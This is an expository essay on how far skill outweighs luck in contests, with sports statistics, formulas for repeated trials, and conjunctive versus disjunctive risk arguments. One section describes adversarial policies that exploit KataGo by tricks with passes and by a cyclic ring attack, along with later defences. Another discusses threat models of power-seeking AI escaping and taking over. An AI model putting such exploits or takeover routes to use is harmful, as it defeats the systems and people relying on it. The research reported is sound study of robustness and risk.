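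Suppose a town has a hundred bakeries and anyone can open another. An economist can predict that the price of bread will stay close to the cost of making it. If one bakery finds a cheaper method and the others can copy it, the price should fall. These forecasts hold whichever bakeries survive, as long as no bakery's early success lets it shut out the rest. To predict which ones will survive, we would have to compare the bakeries and judge how much of the difference in their results comes from skill rather than luck.

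## Skill gaps, luck and the number of decisive events

If one bakery earns more than its neighbour this month, its baker may be more skilled or just luckier. The answer should be clearer after several years, because a skill gap helps the same baker every month, while luck sometimes helps one and sometimes the other. Sport offers the best evidence on how much repetition this takes, since leagues record every result and change their rules very little.

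### How a small edge grows

Suppose a contest goes to whichever side wins the majority of points, and one side has a 55% chance of winning each point, independently of the others. Its chance of winning the contest is 55% with one point, about 63% with 11, about 84% with 101 and over 99.9% with 1,001.

As with the biased coin, the stronger side's chance of winning the contest depends on how its expected lead compares with the luck. If p is the stronger side's chance of winning a point, its expected lead after n points is (2p − 1)n, and the standard deviation of the lead, which measures the luck, is 2√(np(1 − p)). The expected lead grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. If the stronger side wins 55% of points, its expected lead is about one standard deviation after 100 points and more than three after 1,000. Halving the edge roughly quadruples the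 number of points needed for the same chance of winning the contest. A side that wins 51% of points needs about 2,500 points to win the contest 84% of the time, compared with 101 for a side that wins 55%.

Some contests continue until one side is far enough ahead. A tennis game that reaches deuce, for example, ends when a player leads by two points. To find the stronger side's chance of being first to lead by a points, let q = 1 − p and take any sequence of points that ends in its victory. If the weaker side won k of those points, the stronger side won k + a, so the sequence has probability p^(k+a) q^k. Now reverse the result of every point. The weaker side wins this mirror-image contest, which has probability q^(k+a) p^k. The original sequence is (p/q)^a times as likely as its mirror image, whatever k is. Every victory has exactly one mirror image, and the contest is certain to end eventually,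 so the stronger side wins with probability

p^a/(p^a + q^a).

A side that wins 55% of points has a 60% chance of being the first to lead by two, a 73% chance for a lead of five and a 98% chance for a lead of 20. Reaching a lead of 20 takes 193 points on average. A contest of fixed length would need about 440 points to be equally reliable, because it continues even after one side is far ahead.

The same reasoning applies to a war of attrition in which each side gives up once it has fallen a certain number of losses behind. If both can afford to fall 20 behind, the 55% side wins 98% of the time. If it can afford only five while its opponent can still afford 20, its chance is

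(1 − r⁵)/(1 − r²⁵), where r = q/p,

which is about 64%. With no edge at all it would be 20%. A skill gap can therefore make up for smaller reserves, but a forecaster has to know both.

### How often the weaker team wins

An *upset* is a win by the side that was less likely to win. Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, counted upsets in more than 300,000 games from five professional leagues. They had no direct measure of strength, so they counted a game as an upset if the winner had the worse record on the day of the game. A draw counted as half an upset.

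In *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* (2017), Lopez, Matthews and Baumer estimated team strength from betting odds instead. They first checked that the odds matched the results, then used a decade of odds to simulate games between randomly chosen teams in four American leagues.

| League | Upset rate (Ben-Naim and colleagues) | Better team's median chance on neutral ground (Lopez and colleagues) | Home team's chance against an equal opponent (Lopez and colleagues) |
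|---|---|---|---|
| English soccer, top division | 45.2% | – | – |
| Baseball (MLB) | 44.1% | 56% | 54.0% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 41.4% | 57% | 55.5% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 36.5% | 67% | 62.0% |
| American football (NFL) | 36.4% | 64% | 58.9% |

The two methods agree well, although they cover different periods. A team with a worse record isn't always the worse team, but this hardly affects the upset rates. They changed by less than one percentage point on average when Ben-Naim and colleagues left out games between teams with similar records, or the first half of every season. The last column shows that playing at home is worth nearly as much to a basketball team as the typical skill gap between two teams.

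A team with a 67% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series about 83% of the time, while a team with a 56% chance wins it only 63% of the time. The 56% team would need a best-of-75 series to reach 85%. Lopez and colleagues simulated whole playoffs and also concluded that baseball would need series of roughly 75 games to favour the better teams as strongly as basketball does.

A baseball season is long enough to average out much of the luck in individual games. If every game were a fair coin toss, teams' shares of wins would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in baseball, where teams have averaged 155 games a season, and 0.13 in American football, where they have averaged 14. The actual standard deviations are 0.084 and 0.210. Dividing the square of each coin-toss figure by the square of the actual one gives luck's share of the variance, which is roughly 23%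 for baseball records and 40% for football records. A baseball team's final record is therefore better evidence of its skill than a football team's, even though a single football game is easier to predict.

*Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo, 2017) made a similar comparison for 1,503 seasons of basketball, soccer, volleyball and handball. Most handball leagues were indistinguishable from pure chance. In Spain's top soccer league, removing the three teams furthest from the average was enough to make the other 17 look random. Those 17 may still have differed in skill, because removing the most extreme teams would narrow the spread in any league, and small skill gaps are hard to detect in one season.

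### One match as an experiment

Soccer teams score few goals, so a match contains few decisive events. Skinner and Freeman (2009), in *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, asked how confident we can be that the winner was the stronger team on the day. In their simplest model, each team scores at random at its own average rate, and we know nothing about either rate before the match. After a 1–0 result, this model gives a 25% chance that the losing team had the higher rate. The chance is 31% after 2–1 and 6% after 3–0.

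A soccer team generally has to win by at least three or four goals before we can be 90% confident that it is the better team. Only five of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup had a large enough margin. The results are even less informative under a more realistic model, because real teams are closer in ability than the simple model assumes.

Skinner and Freeman checked their estimates using sets of three teams that had all played one another at World Cups. A circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would never occur if the stronger team always won, and would occur a quarter of the time if every match were a coin toss. They found 17 circles among the 147 sets without a draw, or 12%, compared with the 16% that their model implied. World Cup soccer is therefore far from random, even though a single match is weak evidence of which team is better.

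If rare scoring makes upsets more likely, low-scoring sports should have more upsets. *Why is soccer so popular* (Vicente, Alleck and colleagues, 2024) compared men's international tournaments in 12 team sports. A team counted as weaker if its record in earlier tournaments ranked it well below its opponent. Weaker teams won or drew 37% of their matches against such opponents in water polo, 36% in soccer, 31% in field hockey and 30% in ice hockey, but only 7% in rugby and 5% in roller hockey. Counting draws as successes raises soccer's figure, and ranking teams by only the previous tournament lowers it to 22%.

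Across the 12 sports, those with rarer scoring had slightly fewer upsets. This is weak evidence against the effect of repetition, because the skill gaps between national teams differ from sport to sport. If a few countries are far better than the rest at roller hockey, they will win most of their matches however many goals are scored. We would have to compare contests of different lengths between the same opponents to isolate the effect.

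### Close opponents and luck that skill cannot overcome

An upset can happen because the two sides are close in skill, or because the game involves luck that no amount of skill can overcome. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) separates these explanations. In its model, a coin toss decides a fraction α of games and skill influences the rest, so even an infinitely good player loses α/2 of their games. For roulette α is 1, and for chess it may be zero.

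They also measure *depth of competition*, the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors. One level is the gap at which the better side wins 73% of the time when α is zero. The better side wins 88% of the time with a gap of two levels, 95% with three and more than 99% with five.

Competition is shallow in sports and games. The estimated depth is 0.68 levels for tournament Scrabble, 1.01 for professional basketball, 1.17 for online chess and 1.73 for men's international soccer. Animal hierarchies are much deeper, at about 13 levels for a group of baboons and 100 for a group of hyenas. In most of the sports and games, Jerdee and Newman found little evidence of luck beyond what the small skill gaps imply. Human and animal social hierarchies often show some of this extra luck, so a competitor far down the order occasionally beats one near the top.

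These results suggest that most upsets in sport would disappear if skill gaps were wider. They don't measure how many levels separate a chess champion from a beginner, because depth depends on who is competing. A tournament among grandmasters would look shallow even though chess as a whole is deep. Games between very unequal opponents, where a small α would be easiest to detect, are also rare in sport.

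Repetition overcomes both kinds of luck, as long as the luck in each game is independent of the luck in the others. If α is 0.2, even a perfect player loses one game in ten. But if the first player to lead by three games wins the match, the perfect player wins more than 99.8% of matches.

### Leagues and knockouts

The format of a competition determines how many games a team can lose and still win the competition. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) compares leagues with knockouts in a model in which the weaker team wins any game with the same probability, q.

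A knockout between N teams takes only N − 1 games, but one defeat eliminates a team, so the champion has to win log₂ N games in a row. If there are 16 teams and the weaker team wins each game with probability 0.4, the best team wins all four of its games 13% of the time (0.6⁴) and the worst team 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). Doubling the number of teams adds one round, which reduces the worst team's chance only to 40% of what it was.

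In a league, every team plays every other, so a strong team can recover from a defeat. To finish first, the worst team would have to be lucky in a large share of its games, and its chance of doing so shrinks exponentially as the league grows. Doubling the size of a large league roughly squares that chance, so one in a thousand would become about one in a million.

The best team still has no guarantee of winning the league, because the second-best is so close behind. Ben-Naim and Hengartner, in *How to Choose a Champion*, work out how long a season would have to be. Over t games against random opponents, the best team's expected lead over the team ranked nth is

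(1 − 2q) × t × (n − 1)/(N − 1).

In a league of N teams that each play t games, the variation in a team's wins due to luck grows in proportion to √t. Comparing this variation with the gap in wins due to skill shows that roughly the top N/√t teams have a realistic chance of finishing first. In an ordinary league t is proportional to N, which leaves about √N contenders. Separating the best team from the second-best requires each team to play about N² games, or about N³ games in total. A 20-team league in which teams play each other twice has 380 games, whereas N³ is 8,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they show how the required number of games grows with N rather than its exact value. In simulations with N³ games, the best team came first about 70% of the time.

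Preliminary rounds are much more efficient. If N teams play a few games each and only the leaders, who are the hardest to tell apart, go on to a longer final league, the total falls to about N^(9/5) games. Ben-Naim and Hengartner simulated this format with 10, 100 and 1,000 teams. The best team again won 70% of the time, and the champion was one of the best three 98% of the time.

Ben-Naim and colleagues simulated the four American leagues with realistic upset rates and season lengths. The best team finished with the best record in only 30% to 32% of seasons in baseball, American football and ice hockey, and in 45% of seasons in basketball. A forecast that one of the strongest teams will finish first is therefore much safer than a forecast that names the team.

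The model exaggerates the chances of very weak teams because it gives the worst team the same chance against the best as against the second-worst. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest making the probability of an upset depend on the gap between the teams. But the difference between the formats does not depend on that assumption. Skinner and Freeman estimate that the best team among the last 16 at a soccer World Cup wins the trophy about 28% of the time, since it must win four matches in a row, each with about a 27% risk that the better team loses. Their calculation uses an average risk, so a team far ahead of its rivals should do better.

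### Not knowing who is stronger

A long contest makes the stronger side very likely to win, but a forecaster still has to know which side that is. Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that our favourite wins 60% of points, and a 20% chance that we have misjudged the two sides and it wins only 40%. Our forecast for a single point should be

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The favourite's chance of winning rises to about 79% in a contest of 101 points, but it can never exceed 80%, however long the contest lasts, because playing more points averages out luck without reducing our initial uncertainty about the skill gap. If we had treated the 56% as a known chance of winning each independent point, we would have put the favourite's chance in a very long contest close to 100%.

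Watching the contest can reduce this ignorance. In the example, we start with odds of 4 to 1 that the favourite is stronger. Each point it wins multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each point it loses divides them by 1.5. If the favourite goes three points ahead, we can be 93% sure that it is stronger. If it falls four points behind, we should think it slightly more likely to be the weaker one. A forecaster who has to commit before the start cannot use this information.

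Earlier contests can supply the same kind of evidence, although small gaps take many results to establish. A side with a 55% chance of winning each point must play about 400 points before its expected score is two standard deviations above an even split. Large gaps take far fewer results, because a player who was only equal to the opponent would win at least nine games out of ten only about 1% of the time.

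Records also become less useful with age because teams change, so they have to be recent as well as long. Lopez and colleagues estimate that from one season to the next, a team's expected strength moves 31% of the way back to the league average in American football and 46% of the way in ice hockey.

### Luck that affects every event

A shock that affects every event has the same effect on a forecast as not knowing the skill gap. Suppose a basketball team has a 67% chance of winning each game, but its best player is injured just before a best-of-seven series and the chance falls to 45%. Its chance of winning the series then falls from 83% to 39%. The injury doesn't average out over the series, because the player misses every game.

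Even a weak correlation between events limits how much averaging can reduce the effect of luck, as it does with atoms near a phase transition. Suppose a side wins 55% of points on average, but shared conditions such as weather or illness raise or lower its chance on every point in a contest. If these shifts follow a bell curve and give any two points a correlation of just 0.01, the side would win even an endless contest only about 84% of the time. A forecaster therefore learns little from the number of events without some idea of how independent they are.

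Only decisive events help make an outcome predictable, and there can be far fewer of them than events overall. A soccer final may include hundreds of passes and dozens of shots before a penalty shootout settles it, and Skinner and Freeman treat shootouts as nearly random. An army may fight a thousand skirmishes, but if they have no effect on the one battle that decides the war, the war is no easier to predict than that battle. A side with a 40% chance in each battle would win a majority of 101 independent battles only about 2% of the time, but it would have a 40% chance of winning the war if it could stake the whole war on one of them.

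## Fixed rules and clear objectives

A basketball team's record helps us predict the result of its next game because that game will have the same rules and the team will again be trying to win. If either of these changed, the record would be less useful, even if the players were just as good.

### What fixed rules contribute

Rules limit what the weaker side can try. A chess player who is losing to a champion can't move twice in a row or put a captured rook back on the board. He has to find a legal way out, and the champion has spent years learning to prevent that. In a street fight, the weaker man can pull a knife or call his friends, and then his opponent's boxing record does little to predict the outcome.

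Fixed rules also make old results comparable with new ones. A forecaster who had watched only Smith's double auctions would have predicted the wrong price when Smith changed the rules so that only sellers could name prices.

Fixed rules also determine who has won. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, those stones stay on the board, and an empty area bordered by both players' stones earns neither player points.

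*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained to exploit this difference. Its opponent was KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. KataGo normally combines a neural network's judgement with a search through possible continuations, but here it played without the search. The new program took one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the new program passed too, and KataGo lost on the count. This happened in 99.9% of games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted one move before the end that KataGo would win by an average of about 135 points, but it lost by an average of about 86. KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, so even a player with long experience of them can misjudge who is winning.

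### A strong player who wants to lose

If we know what a skilled player wants, we know which end states she will steer toward. Suppose a chess champion beats a club player in 98% of games when she tries to win and in 1% when she tries to lose, and ignore draws. If w is the probability that she is trying to win, our forecast of a win should be

0.98w + 0.01(1 − w).

When w is 1, the forecast is 98%. When w is 0.9, it falls to about 88%, and when w is 0.5, it falls to 49.5%, even though the champion is just as strong. As with doubt about which side is stronger, a longer match doesn't remove this uncertainty if her aim stays the same throughout. But we can learn about her aim from the results. If we start out 90% sure that she is trying to win and she loses the first game, we should then be only about 15% sure.

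Once we know that she wants to lose, we can be confident again, this time of her defeat, because a chess player can simply resign. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) remark in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that losing is often easier than winning.

A player's skill makes an outcome predictable only if the player cares about that outcome. A teacher who wants her game with a pupil to last an hour will pass up quick wins and perhaps let the pupil recover from mistakes. Her skill helps us predict how long the game will last, but we can't say much about who will win.

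### When A beats B and B beats C

Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength with a single number. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. We can use these ratings to forecast a game between players who have never met, provided that skill is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest exception. No rating could rank its three moves, because rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock.

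Some of the cycles that Skinner and Freeman counted at World Cups were probably due to luck. Unlike true cycles, these would disappear if the same teams played each other often enough.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain enormous cycles. In their proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves. Each player then looks up the two identities in a table that lists who should win, and the player listed as the loser gives up. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle that includes every player. In Go, a player can send about 1,000 bits by choosing the order in which to fill half of the board, so the game has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

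Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that most cycles occur at middling levels of skill, with few among the best players or the very worst. If we draw skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, the result looks like a spinning top.

They tested the idea on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. For most of the games they created about 1,000 programs by varying how deeply two standard methods searched, including some programs that tried to lose. After working out the result of every pairing, they found the mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average. They set aside the programs in this mixture as the first cluster, then repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means many programs of similar strength counter one another. The clusters were largest at middling strength and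 shrank toward the strongest and weakest programs.

The pattern did not hold for Blotto, a game that theorists use to study conflict. Each player secretly divides the same number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. With six troops and three battlefields, (1, 3, 2) beats (3, 2, 1) on two battlefields, as (2, 1, 3) does against (1, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1) does against (2, 1, 3). Better play doesn't remove this cycle, and the clusters kept growing as skill increased.

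The choice of programs limits the evidence for the spinning top. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, and the researchers generated most of their programs by general search. They did not look for a program that was bad at the game but good at beating one particular champion.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Wang and colleagues looked for that. Their experiment is a hard test of forecasts based on skill, because the rules were fixed, both sides played to win and the gap in skill was known. The strength of the Go program KataGo depends on its number of *visits*, the steps of search it makes before each move. They estimated that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points above the best human, which corresponds to odds of over 30 to 1. They got this figure by comparing KataGo, through other programs, with one that had won all 20 of its games against four top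 professionals, so the estimate assumes transitivity.

Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that did not learn. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its workings. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It practised first on early, weak versions of KataGo, then on stronger ones that searched more.

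After the trick with the passes, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained another, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It won by a different method, the *cyclic attack*, in which the adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

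The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Even with a billion visits, it played a losing move in all five positions tested in which it could still have saved the game.

The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and when the team put it on a public server, it ranked at about the level of a beginner. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

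A strong human player on the team then learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo program on the same server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before this, though people had used KataGo since 2019. Anyone who bet on KataGo against a human in those years would almost always have won. The skill gap was real, but it had been measured against ordinary opponents, so it didn't predict results against an opponent who had trained to find KataGo's particular mistakes.

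The adversary had two advantages that a challenger may lack. It could play about a million practice games against its opponent, and its opponent never learned from a defeat. When it played two other superhuman programs without practising against them first, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. A human champion who lost a ring of stones this way would be unlikely to fall for the same tactic again. However, the human expert did not need a million practice games, and he also beat a different program.

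### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could hardly win a game. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, so for the second defence they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

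The table shows how often the adversary won. Each defended network faced an adversary trained against that network, so the attack differs from row to row.

| Network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
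| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. They look much alike to a human, and an amateur can defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues also found a new "gift" attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, then can't take back what it needs because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

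The defences did help. Attacks generally required more compute, and one new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Any single attack was easy to defend against, as long as the attacker did not adapt. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a wide enough range of practice attacks might eventually make a program safe, or that a program could keep learning while it plays.

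*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cites the 97% figure, but that figure applies to a network from June 2022. The latest KataGo network in the table dates from May 2024, and KataGo's site lists newer networks and software from 2025. The win rates therefore don't show how KataGo would do in 2026. They do show that the weakness remained after about 17 months of training against it.

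### Positions that chess engines misjudge

Chess engines also misjudge some positions. A *fortress* is a position in which the side with fewer pieces can't win but can keep the other side out forever. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks that can't break through, while Black moves his king back and forth. A beginner can tell this is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Under this rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

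*Diversifying AI* (2023) describes similar trouble with variants of a drawn position named after the physicist Roger Penrose. Stockfish failed to recognise the draw in one variant with many extra black pawns, and the researchers suggest that engines may go wrong when one side's material advantage is large enough. Stockfish has a milder problem with the positions in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), where it often needs a long search to find the best line, probably because there are many pieces on the board and so many possibilities to check.

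A commenter on the forum post explains that the fortress problem has lasted because Stockfish's developers test every change by having versions of the engine play each other. Fortresses are so rare in these games that detecting them has not been worth the added complexity. The test selects for strength against other versions of Stockfish, much as KataGo's training selected for strength against other versions of KataGo.

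Stockfish still beats every human, and the post uses it to argue that a player can dominate without being perfect. A fortress only gets the weaker player a draw, and he first has to survive long enough against Stockfish to build one. If a club player managed this once in 100 games and lost the rest, he would score half a point out of 100. KataGo's weakness was much more damaging because the adversary could bring about the ring in almost every game, and capturing it was usually enough to win.

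## Many independent routes to the same result

The first program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo relied on a single trick and stopped winning once they blocked it. An opponent with many ways to win is harder to stop, and we may even be able to predict that one of those ways will work without knowing which. Similarly, bacteria can become resistant to some antibiotics through any of about a dozen genes, so we may be able to predict resistance without knowing which gene will be responsible.

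### Ten unlikely routes

Let route i succeed with probability pᵢ. The result fails to happen only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, we can multiply their chances of failure, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ stands for the product over all the routes. Ten routes with a 20% chance each give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A forecaster who bet against any particular route would usually win, but one who bet against all ten together would usually lose.

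Now suppose that all ten routes require the same key, and there is a 50% chance of getting it. If each route has a 20% chance of working with the key and none without it, the chance that at least one works falls from 89% to about 45%. Part of this drop occurs because each route now has only a 10% chance overall. Ten independent routes at 10% would still give a 65% chance, so the rest of the drop comes from sharing the key. Adding more routes hardly helps, because even a thousand can't raise the chance above 50%.

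If the ten routes always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 20%, the same as for a single route. The chance can also exceed the 89% for independent routes if the routes work in different circumstances. For example, if five routes each work in a different one of five equally likely kinds of weather, success is certain. So if all we know is that each of ten routes has a 20% chance, the total could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

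Trying the routes one after another can also change the odds. If each failure alerts the opponent and halves the next route's chance, ten routes starting at 20% give a total of only 35%. If the attacker learns something useful from each failure, the total is higher than the 89% for independent routes.

### Telling the same story both ways

Other outcomes happen only if every step succeeds. Ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, will all succeed only 11% of the time. This is the first calculation from the defender's position, since a defender who faces ten attacks, each with a 20% chance of success, has to stop all ten.

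An argument is *disjunctive* if any one of several events is enough for its conclusion, and *conjunctive* if all of them must happen. A disjunctive argument for disaster is also a conjunctive argument about safety, because safety requires avoiding every route to the disaster. Real cases can mix the two. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if A and B are both true, or if C is true.

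*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known conjunctive estimate of the risk from AI. Carlsmith considers a catastrophe by 2070 that requires six premises to be true, and estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones.

| Premise | Chance that it holds | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how to gain power, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 35% |
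| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that would not | 40% | 60% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 35% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

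Multiplying the middle column gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. In an appendix, Carlsmith uses the last column to present the argument in reverse. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the premises fails, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding it. With the same numbers, safety now looks like the outcome with many routes.

Carlsmith is unsure of these figures. With low-end and high-end inputs, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also calls the product a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

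### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares reaches a much higher figure by treating survival as the conjunctive outcome. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because "a lot of things need to go right" for humanity to survive. At least one leading organisation must know a workable plan for using advanced AI safely and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must find every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that succeeds first must also tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and stop its technology from leaking. He gives no separate probabilities for these requirements.

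He anticipates the objection that they are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one would probably be good at meeting the others. This can matter a lot. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 30% chance that humanity is competent and gets each of ten things right 99% of the time, and a 70% chance that it isn't and gets each right half the time. Each thing then has about a 65% chance of going right, and multiplying the ten chances as if they were independent gives about 1%. The true chance that all ten go right is 27%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent.

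Soares accepts that humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He adds that no list of problems, however long, can lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His confidence therefore depends mainly on his low opinion of that competence, and much less on the number of problems listed. He cites the US government's response to COVID in support of that opinion.

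One commenter, titotal, objected that Soares had left out the crucial premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that he expects an early system to be capable enough to do so because human scientific reasoning is so far below what is possible. His argument is about the skill gap, and listing more ways for safety efforts to fail does not support it.

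Soares also reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Carlsmith had condensed his argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Since both used the same premises and multiplied their probabilities, the gap between 5% and 77% comes from the probabilities they assigned, not from a choice between conjunctive and disjunctive arguments.

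### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspects that even his 77% is too low because of what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures now implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

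Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's mistake was more likely in his estimates for the later stages. If Trump passed the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance of passing the last two should have been well above 50%. People find it hard to revise their beliefs this much when they are only imagining the earlier successes.

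People also overlook ways around a stage. Silver had listed a convention fight as the sixth stage, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth that the fight never took place. Because people hesitate to call any stage 98% likely, a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into more stages. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

He had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, as an especially bad example. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he could see only one main path to revival. He also pointed out that businesses get fairly good results by estimating, step by step, how many potential customers will buy. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, and that condensing an argument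 into a few premises can hide this.

Kaufman and Carlsmith are right that multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the correct answer if every stage is necessary and every probability is properly conditional. Yudkowsky's warning is about how badly people estimate those probabilities. In disjunctive arguments, people can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of each route. Somebody might give each of 50 routes a 5% chance because 5% sounds modest, but if the routes are independent, that implies a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each route is 0.1%, the total is only about 5%.

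### Sixty-four stories with shared parts

Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), complains that most discussion of AI risk has followed one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* sets out alternatives at several points in the story, including different ways for an AI to become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and different moments at which it might turn against humanity. These alternatives are a good answer to a critic who refutes one story and concludes that there is no danger, since any detailed story is less probable than the broad outcome it illustrates.

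Combinations of alternatives that share parts are not independent routes, and treating them as independent overstates the chance of the outcome. In a simplified example, disaster requires an AI to pass three stages, which are capability, autonomy and a turn against humanity. Each stage has four routes, and each route independently has a 30% chance of working. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete stories, each with a 2.7% chance. If the stories were independent, the chance of disaster would be 83%. The actual chance is 44%, because the AI has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of passing each stage and must pass all three. The stories are not independent because they share routes, so if all four routes to autonomy fail, all 64 stories fail.

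In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala lists four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage. He stresses that these can overlap, because an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to leap ahead.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that AI could have many advantages over human scientists, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough to outperform us quickly. How much a long list of advantages strengthens this argument depends on whether one obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, could remove several of them at once.

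### Thirteen generators and one flood

Engineers have long dealt with backups that turned out not to be independent. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat define a *common-cause failure* as a single event that affects several components or functions of a system, and explain that it can defeat the redundancy that safety systems depend on.

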